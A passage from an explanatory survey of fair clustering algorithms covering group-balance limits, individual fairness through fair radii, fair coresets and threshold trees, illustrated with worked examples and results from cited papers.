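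Their algorithm first divides people among many more than k candidate centres, so that the small fragment of the population at each centre is already within the limits on group shares. An ordinary k-means algorithm then merges the fragments into k clusters, which keeps the shares within the limits, as before.

The merging step treats each fragment as if all its members were at the fragment's average. It in effect places someone split between several fragments at the mean of those averages, which may be far from their real position. Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on the square of this distance. If the ordinary k-means algorithm is within a factor ρ of its own optimum, the penalty lowers the final factor from 1 + 4ρ to 1 + 2ρ. With a fixed number of features, ρ can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the final factor can be arbitrarily close to 3.

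The proof that no approximation factor below 3 is possible uses data with only one feature. Ordinary k-means is easy to solve exactly on a line, so the difficulty comes entirely from the fairness limits. The proof uses many pairs of heavy points. Each point has weight M, and the two points in a pair are 1 apart. The pairs are arranged in sets, each with one centre too few. If the whole shortage in a set falls on one pair, that pair shares a centre at its midpoint, and the cost is 2M × (1/2)² = M/2. If the fairness limits force the set to spread the shortage over many pairs, the cost is about 3M/2, three times as much. Telling which case applies is as hard as label cover, an NP-hard problem.

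These hard cases involve many overlapping groups, so the proof does not rule out a better factor for just two groups, such as women and men. If each person must go to a single cluster, rounding does not increase the clustering objective but can break the limits by up to 2 people when groups don't overlap. The algorithm is also far from practical because each of its linear programs has on the order of n² variables for n people, or about 900 million for 30,000 people.

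Vakilian's November 2026 paper gives a randomised k-median algorithm whose clusters never violate the pairwise rule. The expected objective value is within a factor of order log k of the optimum. The best previous polynomial-time bound for exact fairness was of order k²ℓt, where ℓ is the number of groups. For ten clusters, four groups and t = 2, k²ℓt is 800 and ln k is about 2.3, though both bounds omit constant factors.

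The algorithm keeps the centres of an ordinary clustering and looks for the cheapest way to move people between them. Tracking a separate count for every group would take far too long. Instead, each centre gets a single whole number b, its base, and must take between b and tb people from every group. This guarantees the pairwise rule. It is also easy to add up. With t = 2, a centre with base 1 takes one or two people from each group, and a centre with base 2 takes two to four. Together they take three to six, which is exactly the range for base 3. The algorithm arranges the centres as the leaves of a tree, so that it needs only one number for each branch, however many groups there are. (If t is not a whole number, it needs two.)

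Replacing real distances with distances along the tree introduces the factor of log k. A smaller factor would also improve the decades-old best known result for k-median with a maximum cluster size. For k-means, the guarantee is much weaker, with a factor of order k log k, but no earlier polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed exact pairwise fairness for k-means with more than two groups and t above 1. An older method achieves a constant factor, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of clusters.

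### Practical methods of 2026

Reassignment leaves the centres where the ordinary algorithm put them. For the six jobseekers, moving the centres after reassignment reduced the clustering objective from 144 to 117. Mantuano and colleagues include this step in a fair version of Lloyd's algorithm, which in each round assigns people under the constraint and then moves the centres. The analyst sets one tolerance, λ, and every cluster must have a balance of at least (1 − λ) times that of the dataset.

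Their three methods differ mainly in how they assign people to clusters. The first solves an integer program, which never splits a person between clusters, and handles up to about 100,000 people and several protected attributes. The second accepts only one protected attribute and places one group at a time. If 40 men have joined a cluster and the required balance is 0.8, the cluster must receive between 32 and 50 women. A minimum-cost flow algorithm finds the best way to fill these quotas, though rounding them can cause small violations of the required balance.

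The third method groups similar people into batches, then assigns whole batches to clusters, counting how many members of each group they contain. The batches can have any mix of groups, whereas fairlets must be balanced and coresets, which are small weighted samples, keep the groups apart. On nearly 2.5 million census records, this method found better clusters than the fast fairlets of Backurs and colleagues and was over 300 times faster. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, which was designed for k-median and had to be adapted. Mantuano and colleagues also let its fairlets contain up to 1,000 people from each group to match the required balance closely, and they found that larger fairlets slow it down.

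*Fair Model-Based Clustering* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as a mixture of k bell-shaped populations and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each one, instead of assigning people one by one. The fitting procedure rewards a good description of the data and penalises the gap between the two groups. This gap is the largest difference, in any cluster, between the proportion of one group placed there and the proportion of the other. For the four jobseekers, the gap is 1 if the clusters split them by sex and 0 if by support hours. The model has only a few numbers to learn for each cluster, however many people there are, so it can learn from small portions of the data at a time.

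On the same census data, Park and colleagues' method took an average of 253 seconds to fit, compared with 2,218 for the fast fairlets and 5,053 for VFC, another fair method. Its clusters had a balance of about 0.90, out of a possible 0.94. When the model learned from a random 5% of the records and then assigned the rest, the clustering cost rose by about 1%. On smaller datasets, VFC had slightly lower clustering costs for the same gap, but on the bank data it could not bring the gap below 0.06. Park and colleagues' method guarantees only approximate fairness, so an analyst with a strict limit would still have to check the counts.

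The model uses the protected attribute during fitting but not when it assigns people to clusters. A person's cluster probabilities depend only on their other features, so a woman and a man who match on those features always get the same probabilities. Fairlets and reassignment don't guarantee this, because filling a quota can make the protected attribute directly affect where a person is assigned.

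## What would it take for clusters to be fair to each person?

Individual fairness is a guarantee for each person, whereas a quota protects a group as a whole. The best-known version, from Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), is that people who are similar with respect to a task should be treated similarly.

One exact definition of individual fairness assumes a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Each person gets a probability for every possible outcome, and two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two jobseekers are 0.1 apart, their chances of landing in a given cluster may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The rule needs probabilities because a firm boundary such as "employment ≤ 5 years" can separate people who are almost alike, such as someone with 4.9 years and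 someone with 5.1. *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* (2020) applies this definition to clustering. Most later work on individual fairness in clustering follows a simpler idea, that everyone should have a cluster centre nearby.

### A centre within reach

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, start from the problem of placing k hospitals in a county. A city resident can reasonably expect a hospital within a mile, but a farmer can't. With n people, each hospital serves n/k of them on average, so a person might hope to find one among the n/k people nearest to them. Person i's fair radius is

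r(i) = the smallest distance from i that takes in at least n/k people, counting i

A set of centres is exactly fair if everyone has a centre within their fair radius.

Mahabadi and Vakilian (2020), in *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering*, justify the same radius by imagining that someone picks the k centres at random. Anyone's n/k nearest people would then include one centre on average, but when k is large, about 37% of these neighbourhoods would have no centre. Exact fairness therefore requires more than random placement provides.

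Exact fairness can also be impossible. Suppose twelve people live at the corners of three squares with sides of length 1, far apart, and a planner can place four centres, each at someone's home. Here n/k is 3, and each person has two neighbours at distance 1, so everyone's fair radius is 1. With four centres for three squares, at least one square has no more than one centre. Even if it has one, the person diagonally opposite is √2, or about 1.41, away from it, or 2 away if people can travel only along the sides of the squares. A centre in the middle of each square would satisfy everyone under straight-line distance, but Jung and colleagues require centres to be members of the dataset. They also prove that deciding whether exact fairness is possible for a given dataset is NP-complete.

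In ordinary clustering, a person's distance from the nearest centre can exceed their fair radius by any factor. *A Scalable Algorithm for Individually Fair K-means Clustering* (Bateni, Epasto and colleagues, 2024) tested k-means with ten clusters on samples of locations from a social network and found that it left someone 60 to 90 times their fair radius from the nearest centre.

### Twice the radius is always possible

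Jung and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that guarantees everyone a centre within twice their fair radius.

1. Compute everyone's fair radius, and make everyone a candidate.
2. Choose the candidate s with the smallest fair radius as a centre.
3. Remove every candidate i whose distance from s is at most r(i) + r(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

The proof has two parts. The first is that every person i ends up within 2r(i) of a centre. When the algorithm removes person i because of centre s, the distance between them is at most r(i) + r(s). Since s had the smallest radius of all remaining candidates, r(s) ≤ r(i), so the distance is at most 2r(i).

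Second, the algorithm never uses more than k centres. Each centre s has a circle of radius r(s) around it. Any later centre s′ was still a candidate after step 3, so its distance from s is more than r(s) + r(s′). If a person were inside both circles, the triangle inequality would put the centres at most r(s) + r(s′) apart, so no two circles share a person. Each circle contains at least n/k of the n people, so there are at most k circles.

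No algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for every kind of distance, because of the three squares with travel along the sides.

Suppose six people live in a village at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of a road, and three farmers live at kilometres 20, 30 and 40. A planner can open three clinics, so n/k is 3. The fair radius is 1 km for the four people in the middle of the village and 2 km for the two at its ends. For the farmers, it is 15, 10 and 20 km, respectively.

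Four villagers tie for the smallest radius. If the algorithm picks the one at 2, it removes the whole village. The villager at 4, for instance, is 2 km away, which is exactly the sum of the two radii. The farmer at 20 stays because they are 18 km away, more than 15 + 1. The algorithm then picks the farmer at 30, removes the other two and stops with only two clinics. The villager at 4 is exactly twice their fair radius from a clinic.

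To use the spare clinic, Jung and colleagues modify the algorithm to remove only people within α times their own radius, then search for a small α with which the algorithm needs no more than k centres. Here α = 1 works and gives clinics at 2, 4 and 30.

Exact fairness is always possible on a line. The planner can choose every third person from the left, at 2, 5 and 40. Anyone's three nearest people, including themselves, are three in a row along the road, and any three in a row include one of those chosen.

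| Clinics at | Total distance (km) | Largest distance as a multiple of the fair radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 20 and 40 (lowest k-median cost) | 19 | 2 |
| 2 and 30 (greedy) | 29 | 2 |
| 2, 4 and 30 (greedy with α = 1) | 25 | 1 |
| 2, 5 and 40 (every third person) | 30 | 1 |
| 1, 4 and 30 (lowest cost with exact fairness) | 24 | 1 |

The k-median solution puts two of the three clinics among the farmers, because avoiding one long trip reduces the total distance more than avoiding several short ones. Exact fairness requires two clinics in the village, which raises the lowest possible total from 19 to 24.

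### Keeping the cost low as well

The greedy algorithm ignores the total distance. Mahabadi and Vakilian limit both the total distance and each person's distance to a centre with a (β, γ) guarantee. The clustering cost is at most β times the lowest cost of any exactly fair set of centres, and everyone has a centre within γ times their fair radius. For k-median, β is 84 and γ is 7.

The algorithm first chooses a few people as anchors. It picks the person with the smallest fair radius, removes everyone whose distance from that anchor is at most six times their own fair radius, and repeats with the people who remain. Each anchor gets a ball, the area within its own fair radius. Next, the algorithm chooses k starting centres and looks for swaps of up to four centres that noticeably lower the clustering objective. It accepts a swap only if every ball still contains a centre.

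The factor of 7 comes from adding two distances. Each person is at most six times their own radius from an anchor, and that anchor has a centre within its own radius, which is no larger than theirs. An exactly fair solution must have a centre in every anchor's ball, so the constraint never excludes such a solution. This allows the comparison with the lowest fair cost.

On the road, the person at 2 is the only anchor, so the algorithm must place a clinic somewhere between 1 and 3. It can therefore return the k-median solution, with a total of 19. This is lower than the 24 in the guarantee because the algorithm is allowed to exceed the fair radii, as this solution does for the villager at 4.

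In experiments on three datasets, Mahabadi and Vakilian's algorithm had a lower k-median cost than that of Jung and colleagues, by a factor of 1.86 on average, but its fairness was worse by a factor of 1.26. A cost factor of 84 is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice, and later work reduced it. Chakrabarty and Negahbani reached (8, 8) in 2021 by rounding a linear program's solution. Vakilian and Yalçıner then reached about (7.08, 3) in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (2021).

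*A Subquadratic Time Approximation Algorithm for Individually Fair k-Center* (Ebbens, Funk and colleagues, 2024) achieves a (2, 2) approximation for k-centre, the best possible in polynomial time unless P = NP. The algorithm is nearly the greedy one. It guesses Δ, the largest distance between a person and their nearest centre in the best fair solution, and removes a candidate who is within twice the smaller of Δ and their own fair radius of a chosen centre. A binary search finds the smallest Δ for which the algorithm needs at most k centres.

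Speed was the other obstacle, because Mahabadi and Vakilian's running time grows with the fifth power of both n and k. Earlier experiments used samples of about 1,000 people. Bateni and colleagues keep the anchors but swap one centre at a time, picking each new centre at random and favouring people far from the current ones. Their method ran on up to 581,012 records in under two hours. In theory, it places everyone within 6 times their fair radius of a centre, and on seven full datasets the worst-off person was between 1.1 and 3.1 times their fair radius away. Others shrink the data first, using coresets. *Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers* (2025) extends the anchor approach to data with outliers and keeps the cost within a constant factor.

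In *Individually Fair Facility Location*, Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026) study the problem of a planner who can open any number of centres but pays for each one. They prove that a radius factor of 3 is the threshold below which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can keep the cost within a constant factor of the fair optimum unless P = NP. The proof uses towns in which every resident has a radius of 1 and is either 1 or 3 away from each possible site. A plan that keeps everyone below 3 can serve residents only from sites at distance 1, so finding a cheap plan means solving set cover, which is hard to approximate. The result also refutes Liu, Xu and Zhang's guarantee, published earlier in 2026, of a cost factor of 2 with no violation of the radii.

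At a radius factor of exactly 3, Dabas and colleagues achieve a cost factor of 1.725. In their tests, over 99.8% of people were within their own radius and everyone was within 1.5 times it, so the worst case seems to be rare.

### Similar company

Similar people can end up in different clusters even when each has a centre nearby. On the road, with clinics at 2 and 4, the villagers at those two points are in different clusters although they live only 2 km apart. *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2020) instead requires each person to be closer, on average, to the members of their own cluster than to those of any other. Deciding whether a dataset has such a clustering is NP-hard in general, but an efficient method exists for data on a line.

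*Feature-Based Individual Fairness in k-Clustering* (Kar, Kosan and colleagues, 2021) requires that each person v share a cluster with at least m_v similar people. The analyst can measure similarity on different features from those used for clustering. Two people count as similar when e^(−d′) exceeds a threshold γ, where d′ is the distance between them on the chosen features.

Putting everyone in one cluster satisfies the rule whenever anything does, but Kar and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fair clustering costs less is NP-complete, even with two centres. Their algorithm, LP-FAIR, uses a linear program to reassign people to the centres of an ordinary clustering, as Bera and colleagues do. If x(v, f) is the fraction of person v assigned to centre f, the new constraint is

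Σ over people u similar to v of x(u, f) ≥ m_v · x(v, f)

If v goes entirely to f, at least m_v similar people must go there too. LP-FAIR then assigns each person to a single centre at random, using the fractions as probabilities. It repeats this several times and keeps the result with the lowest objective value.

Random assignment can separate people whom the linear program's solution kept together. If that solution splits everyone evenly over five centres, only about a fifth of the people similar to v will end up in v's cluster. The theorem therefore guarantees v only slightly fewer than m_v/k similar people, and its proof needs m_v to be above roughly 4k ln n. For 200 people and five clusters, each person's m_v would have to be more than 100. The main experiments used samples of 200 and set m_v to about 20 at most, so the theorem does not cover them.

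Kar and colleagues report that, on average, their method achieves a 34.5% lower k-means objective and 12.5% higher individual fairness than the best of six other methods. None of those six is designed to minimise the k-means objective, so a comparison with ordinary k-means would have been more informative.

The fairness gain seems to combine two measures. LP-FAIR satisfied the rule for 95.5% of people, compared with 93.4% for the greedy method of Jung and colleagues. When every cluster counts equally, the figures are 88% for LP-FAIR and about 72% for the best competing method. The rule was also lenient, since it required only half as many similar people in each person's cluster as an even spread across clusters would give.

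### The same people, measured differently

All of these guarantees depend on how the analyst measures similarity. If a feature is biased, including it in the distance measure makes treating people differently look justified.

The four jobseekers show that clusters can be fair to each person by this measure and still separate the sexes completely. The women are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), the men are at (10, 0) and (10, 4), and n/k is 2. Each person's nearest neighbour is the other person of the same sex, 4 away, so everyone's fair radius is 4. K-means puts the women in one cluster and the men in the other, which leaves everyone 2 from a centre, well within that radius.

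If the same limit applies to each person's distance from the centre of their own cluster, no balanced clustering into two pairs can meet it. Each pair would contain a woman and a man at least 10 apart, so one of them must be at least 5 from their centre, wherever it is. The split by sex is therefore the only way to pair them that keeps the promise to each person.

The result changes with the measure of similarity.

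| Similarity measured on | Fair radius | Distance to centre, split by sex | Distance to centre, split by support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of employment and support hours | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Five-year blocks of employment and support hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Support hours only | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With five-year blocks, both splits meet everyone's fair radius. On support hours alone, each woman has a man with the same need, so everyone's fair radius is 0 and only the split by support meets it.

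The feature-based version lets the analyst choose which people count as similar, but the choice can backfire. Kar and colleagues describe an advertising network that clusters users by behaviour and measures similarity on race and gender. If each of the four jobseekers must share a cluster with someone of the same sex, the only way to form two clusters is to split them by sex. The rule keeps people from being isolated, which may be worthwhile, but it doesn't prevent the clustering from separating the sexes.

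The fair radius also gives little protection to small, remote groups. In the earlier example with 50 people at 0, 50 at 4 and a minority of 10 at 10, two clusters make n/k equal to 55. The nearest 55 people to a minority member include some at 4, so the minority's fair radius is 6. K-means leaves them 5 from their centre, which satisfies the rule even though they account for most of the total squared distance. *Revisiting Priority k-Center* (2021) points out that the fair radius is a special case of an older problem in which each person can have any distance limit, so a planner could also cap everyone's limit at a common maximum.

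### Correcting the measure or adding a group rule

One reply is that the distance should come from outside the data. Dwork and colleagues assume a measure designed for the task, which may differ from the straight-line distance between recorded features. If the jobseekers' employment gaps reflect childcare and don't affect the support they need, a corrected measure would ignore the gaps, as in the last row of the table.

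Someone still has to supply that measure. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) argues that it will often not be a simple function of the features an algorithm has, and that writing it down for a large population could be infeasible. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" means and mentions Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. An arbiter could know things about career breaks that the data do not record, but could also have the bias that the measure is meant to remove.

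Even a sound measure may leave the groups far apart. Dwork and colleagues show that similar treatment leads to equal outcomes between groups when their records are close enough as a whole. They measure closeness by how far, on average, one group's records would have to move to match the other's. For the jobseekers, this distance is 10 on the recorded features and 0 on support hours alone. When the distance is large, they propose forcing equal outcomes while preserving as much individual fairness as possible, which they call "fair affirmative action".

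An analyst can also add a group-balance constraint. In *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026) assign people to centres chosen by another algorithm, within limits on each group's share of a cluster. For k-median, this adds 3 to the approximation factor of the algorithm that chose the centres, and each group's count in a cluster can miss its limits by at most 2 people. They designed the method for centres that must represent the groups, but note that it also works with individually fair centres.

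The combination guarantees each person a nearby centre, but not membership of that centre's cluster. Suppose the centres are the woman at (0, 0) and the man at (10, 4). All four jobseekers have a centre within their fair radius of 4. But to balance the clusters, the algorithm must assign the other woman, at (0, 4), to the man's cluster, whose centre is 10 away. Similarly, a resident who lives beside a hospital but has to use a distant one gains little from living nearby. A limit on the distance to the assigned centre would avoid this, though it would have to be looser than the fair radius. If centres can be averages, the split by support hours keeps everyone within 1.25 times the fair radius of their assigned centre.

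## How can fair clusterings be computed on large datasets?

Ordinary k-means works well on large datasets because it assigns each person to the nearest centre independently of everyone else. With 2.5 million people and ten centres, one round of Lloyd's algorithm needs 25 million distances, and a computer can process the people in any order. Limits on group shares make the assignments depend on one another, so they have to be solved together as a flow problem or a linear program. Pairing 1.25 million women with 1.25 million men starts with computing about 1.6 trillion distances. Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi (2019) point out in *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints* that the running time of several fair methods grows at least with the square of the number of people, so researchers often ran them on samples.

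A coreset is a small sample of weighted points, each representing many people, chosen so that every candidate solution has nearly the same clustering objective value on the sample as on the full data. The slow algorithm then only has to run on the coreset.

### How an ordinary coreset loses the groups

Write P for the full data and S for the coreset. S is an ordinary coreset with error ε if, for every set C of k centres,

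(1 − ε) · cost(P, C) ≤ cost(S, C) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, C)

Suppose 100 people share one spot and another 100 share a second spot 10 away. An ordinary coreset can replace them with two points of weight 100 each, which give exactly the same k-means cost for every set of centres when there is no fairness constraint. Suppose we then place a centre at each spot and require equal numbers of women and men in each cluster. If each spot has 50 women and 50 men, everyone can be assigned to the centre at their own spot, and the cost is 0. If one spot has only women and the other only men, 100 people must be assigned to the far centre, and the cost is 100 × 10² = 10,000. Both datasets have the same ordinary coreset, so the cost of a fair clustering can't be calculated from it.

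It helps to label the points by group and require S to preserve the cost of the best fair clustering. But *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means* (Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler, 2018) shows that when data arrive in parts, the summary of each part can meet this definition while the merged summary does not. For example, one district might have 100 women near 0, half at −0.1 and half at 0.1, and 100 men spread in the same way around 10. Every balanced clustering must group women with men across the gap, so its cost is in the thousands. Replacing the women with one point at 0 and the men with one at 10 changes that cost by less than 5%, wherever the centres are. A second district has the men near 0 and the women near 10. Once the districts merge, the people near 0 form one balanced cluster and those near 10 form another. With centres at 0 and 10, the true cost is 400 ×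 0.1² = 4, but the merged summaries give 0, an error of 100%.

### Preserving every division of the groups

Schmidt and colleagues fix this with a stricter definition. Let K be a table of how many members of each group go to each centre. For every set of k centres and every table K, the lowest-cost assignment that follows K must cost nearly the same on S as on P. (The assignment may split a point of weight 100, for instance by sending 60 to one centre and 40 to another.) The summary of the first district fails this test. When K sends all the women to the centre at 0 and all the men to the centre at 10, the true cost is 2, but the cost on the summary is 0.

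Any limits on group shares define a list of permitted tables. For example, with two clusters and two groups of n/2 people each, perfect balance permits the tables that assign i people from each group to the first centre, for i from 0 to n/2. Because the coreset preserves the cost of every table, it also preserves the lowest cost on any such list, so an analyst can use one coreset to compare several tolerances.

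The union of coresets of this kind, one for each part of a dataset, is a coreset for the whole dataset. This works because any table for the whole dataset splits into one table for each part, and the clustering costs of the parts add up. A computer can therefore summarise the data chunk by chunk, or several computers can share the work. *Fair Clustering in the Sliding Window Model* (2025) uses a similar union for streams in which only the most recent records count.

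A coreset does not correct bias, because its guarantee covers unfair divisions as well as fair ones, including the one that separates the sexes completely. If 1,000 people share each of the four jobseekers' records, four points, each of weight 1,000, reproduce every cost exactly, and k-means on those points still separates the sexes. Someone has to choose the fairness limits, and the coreset only reduces the computation needed to apply them.

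### Lines and batches

Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi first divide people by the exact combination of protected groups they belong to. If the protected attributes are sex and race, for example, Black women form one part and white women another. The number of combinations is called Γ (gamma). Everyone in a part counts towards the same limits, so fairness depends only on how many of them are assigned to each centre. The method builds a coreset for each part, and the union of these coresets is a coreset for the whole dataset, even though the protected groups overlap.

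The steps for one part are as follows.

1. Find k rough centres with a fast ordinary algorithm.
2. Draw lines outwards from each centre in many directions, and move each person to the closest line around their centre.
3. Go along each line and collect neighbours into batches. For k-median, close a batch before its members' total distance from their average exceeds ε/(30k) times the best unconstrained cost.
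4. Replace each batch with one point at its average, weighted by the number of people. (K-means needs two points, placed so that they keep the batch's average and its spread.)

The proof depends on how clusters are arranged along a line. In k-means, each cluster is a single unbroken stretch, even when a table fixes its size. If someone assigned to the left-hand centre were further right than someone assigned to the right-hand centre, swapping their assignments would never increase the total squared distance. In k-median, the people in the middle may be assigned to a centre on the line, and those at both ends to a centre far from it. Huang and colleagues prove that k clusters never need more than 2k − 1 stretches. So only a few batches straddle a boundary or contain a centre, and the limit in step 3 keeps their combined error small.

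The coreset has on the order of Γk²ε^(−d) points for k-median and Γk³ε^(−d−1) for k-means, where d is the number of features. Neither size depends on the number of people, but both grow exponentially with the number of features. At ε = 0.1, ε^(−d) is a million with six features and ten billion with ten.

### Tests on four datasets

The published program avoids most of this explosion by choosing lines to suit the data instead of covering every direction. Huang and colleagues tested it with three clusters and two protected attributes per dataset, except for Athlete, where they used only sex. They drew 500 random combinations of centres and tables and recorded the largest error. These are the k-median results for a permitted error of 20%:

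| Dataset | People | Features | Coreset points | Largest error | Seconds to build | Seconds to solve: coreset / full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 50,000 | 6 | 215 | 4.4% | 0.3 | 0.01 / 7.1 |
| Bank | about 45,000 | 10 | 1,101 | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.05 / 5.5 |
| Diabetes | about 100,000 | 29 | 34,271 | 1.6% | 16.0 | 3.3 / 17.5 |
| Athlete | about 200,000 | 3 | 685 | 2.6% | 3.8 | 0.02 / 74.9 |

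"Solve" here means finding the assignment that minimises the clustering objective for given centres and a given table. On Adult, a coreset of 215 points replaced the data on 50,000 people. On Diabetes, building a coreset and solving on it took longer than solving the full problem once, so it would save time only if an analyst reused the coreset many times. At a permitted error of 10%, the Diabetes coreset kept 85,822 points and took 141 seconds to build. For k-means with a permitted error of 20%, the observed errors were below 3% on Adult and Bank but about 11% on the other two datasets.

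The error figures may make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Most random centres are bad and give high objective values, so the relative error could be larger near the best clusterings, which matter most. The figures are also for only three clusters, which is few given that the size bounds grow with k² or k³.

Coresets also made whole algorithms faster. On about 2.5 million census records, with a permitted error of 50%, the reassignment method of Bera and colleagues took 1,049 seconds on the full data and 31 with a coreset, including the time to build it. The fast fairlets of Backurs and colleagues went from 451 seconds to 44. The reassignment method's reported objective value, where lower is better, also fell by more than two-thirds. A coreset with a 50% error can understate this value by half, which is not enough to explain the drop. Huang and colleagues suspect that the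 standard k-means program used to supply the centres found poor ones on the full data.

### Sampling by group and distance

Drawing people at random is simpler than drawing lines, but a plain random sample can miss a rare group. If 20 of 10,000 people belong to a group, a random sample of 200 contains none of them about two-thirds of the time. When the sample contains none, an upper limit on the group's share has no effect, and no clustering of the sample can meet a lower limit above zero. If the sample includes one member, that person gets a weight of 50, although the group has only 20 people.

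Sampling each group separately solves that problem but can still miss a few distant people who account for much of the clustering objective. Huang and colleagues tested this method as a baseline, with samples as large as their coresets. With 83 points, its error for k-means on the Athlete dataset reached 152%, compared with 13% for their coreset.

Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and Simonov (2020), in *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces*, build a coreset by sampling by group and by distance. They find rough centres and surround each one with rings whose radius doubles from one to the next. If a group has at most s members in a ring, they keep them all with weight 1. Otherwise they pick s of them at random and give each a weight equal to the number of group members in that ring divided by s. The sample size s is of order k log n/ε³. A rare group is therefore kept whole, and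 most of the reduction in size comes from the large groups. People in the same ring are about equally far from the rough centre, except in the innermost ring, where everyone is close to it, so no single person can distort the estimate much.

The resulting k-median coreset has on the order of

Γ · k² · ε⁻³ · log n · (log n + d · log(1/ε))

points for n people. The number of features now enters only in proportion, so 29 features are no longer hopeless. In exchange, the size grows slowly with n, and the k-means version has a factor of k⁷.

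The proof is harder than for ordinary clustering because a table can require one sampled point to be split between centres. A woman with weight 40 stands for 40 women, and the table may require 25 to go to one centre and 15 to another. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues handle this by treating the assignment as a flow through a network, a technique from earlier work on centres with limited capacity.

### How small can a fair coreset be?

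Braverman and colleagues (2022) later removed the dependence of coreset size on both n and d for fair k-median. *Coresets for Constrained Clustering* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reduced the size further. For clusters of prescribed size, *Coresets for Capacitated Clustering via Dual Concentration* (Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and colleagues, 2026) gave coresets whose size grows almost in proportion to k. Applying this method separately to each combination of groups gives a fair coreset, by the argument of Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi.

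| Method | Size for fair k-median, up to constants and some logarithms |
|---|---|
| Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi | Γk²ε^(−d) |
| Bandyapadhyay and colleagues | Γk²ε⁻³ · log n · (log n + d · log(1/ε)) |
| Braverman and colleagues | Γk³ε⁻⁶ |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Γk²ε⁻⁴ |
| Prabhu and colleagues, applied to each combination | Γkε⁻⁴ |

Small errors in the head count can greatly increase the total distance. Suppose two towns 100 km apart have 500 people each, everyone lives 1 km from the local clinic, and each clinic must take exactly 500 people. The total distance is 1,000 km. If a sample gives the towns weights of 490 and 510, ten people have to travel to the other town's clinic, and the total nearly doubles. Prabhu and colleagues therefore rescale the weights in their Euclidean method so that each rough cluster keeps exactly its original total.

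Their other idea, which they credit to ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, is to work with what economists would call prices. Give each centre i a surcharge βᵢ and let each person p choose the centre with the lowest distance plus surcharge. If centre cᵢ must take hᵢ people, the cost of the best assignment is

max over β of [ Σ over p of minᵢ (d(p, cᵢ) + βᵢ) − Σ over i of hᵢβᵢ ]

For example, take people at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and centres at 0 and 10 that must take two people each. With a surcharge of 4 at the first centre, each person's lowest sum of distance and surcharge is 5, 6, 7 and 1 respectively, which add up to 19. Subtracting 2 × 4 leaves 11, the total distance when the person at 3 goes to the far centre and everyone else goes to their nearest. Once the surcharges are fixed, each person's term is again independent of the others, so a random sample can estimate the sum well.

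Newer work is already overtaking these bounds. *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* (Huang, Li and Wu, 2026) cites a newer paper on fair coresets and reports that Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam have since settled the best possible coreset size for centres with capacities. The formulas are also poor guides to practice. For ten clusters and ε = 0.1, kε⁻⁴ is 100,000 points for each combination of groups, more than the whole Adult dataset.

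### People missing from the summary

Individual fairness needs a different kind of coreset, because a table of group counts does not record whether each person has a centre within their fair radius. Chhaya and colleagues studied this problem in 2022. If a summary leaves someone out, a clustering computed from it may not place a centre within that person's fair radius. On the road with villagers at kilometres 0 to 5, suppose a summary keeps the villager at 4 and drops the one at 3, both of whom have a fair radius of 1 km. A clinic at 5 satisfies the villager at 4 but is 2 km from the one at 3.

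The damage is limited if everyone dropped has a close neighbour in the summary. Let person i be within δ of a kept person j. Their fair radii, measured on the full data, differ by at most δ. If j has a centre within γ times their own radius, the triangle inequality gives

distance from i to a centre ≤ γ · r(j) + δ ≤ γ · r(i) + (γ + 1)δ

So a summary can keep the promise approximately, with an extra distance that shrinks as the summary becomes denser.

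### Building a tree from a coreset

The fair coresets above are not guaranteed to preserve the cost of threshold trees, with or without fairness limits. They preserve the lowest assignment cost for each table, whereas a tree assigns people by cuts on their features. If a woman with 4.9 years of employment and another with 5.1 become one point at 5.0 with weight 2, the cut "employment ≤ 5" puts both on the same side, though it separates them in the full data. The distances barely change, but the group counts in both leaves are wrong. These definitions do not address whether a small summary could preserve the cost of every threshold tree under fairness limits.

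An analyst can still use a coreset to find good fair centres, which is the slow part, and then build the tree on the full data. Assigning a person to a leaf takes only a few comparisons, so the analyst can quickly count every group in every leaf exactly, even with millions of people.

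## Why can a fair clustering be impossible to explain with a small tree?

An analyst can check whether a threshold tree is balanced by counting the women and men in each leaf, but if it isn't, there may be no better tree. A threshold tree assigns people by their features alone, so two people with the same features always reach the same leaf, but a group-balance constraint may require them to be in different clusters.

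Suppose the only feature is years of unbroken employment, and two women have 0 years and two men have 10. If two clusters must each have as many women as men, each must get one woman and one man. No tree of any size can do this, because every split on employment sends both women the same way. An algorithm that fills quotas can separate them, but its choice of which woman goes where is arbitrary. Identical records are common in survey data. Six yes-or-no features, for example, allow only 64 different records.

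A tree of any size must fail only when people with identical features are in different clusters. Shati, Cohen and McIlraith (2023), in *Optimal Decision Trees For Interpretable Clustering with Constraints (Extended Version)*, prove that a deep enough tree can reproduce any other clustering. Such a tree may need many leaves for each cluster, though, and a tree with one leaf per person explains very little.

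### When a cut is fair

Suppose a tree cuts a feature at θ. Write F_g(θ) for the proportion of group g at or below θ, F(θ) for the same proportion among everybody, and r_g for the group's share of the whole dataset. The group's share of the lower side is then

r_g × F_g(θ) / F(θ)

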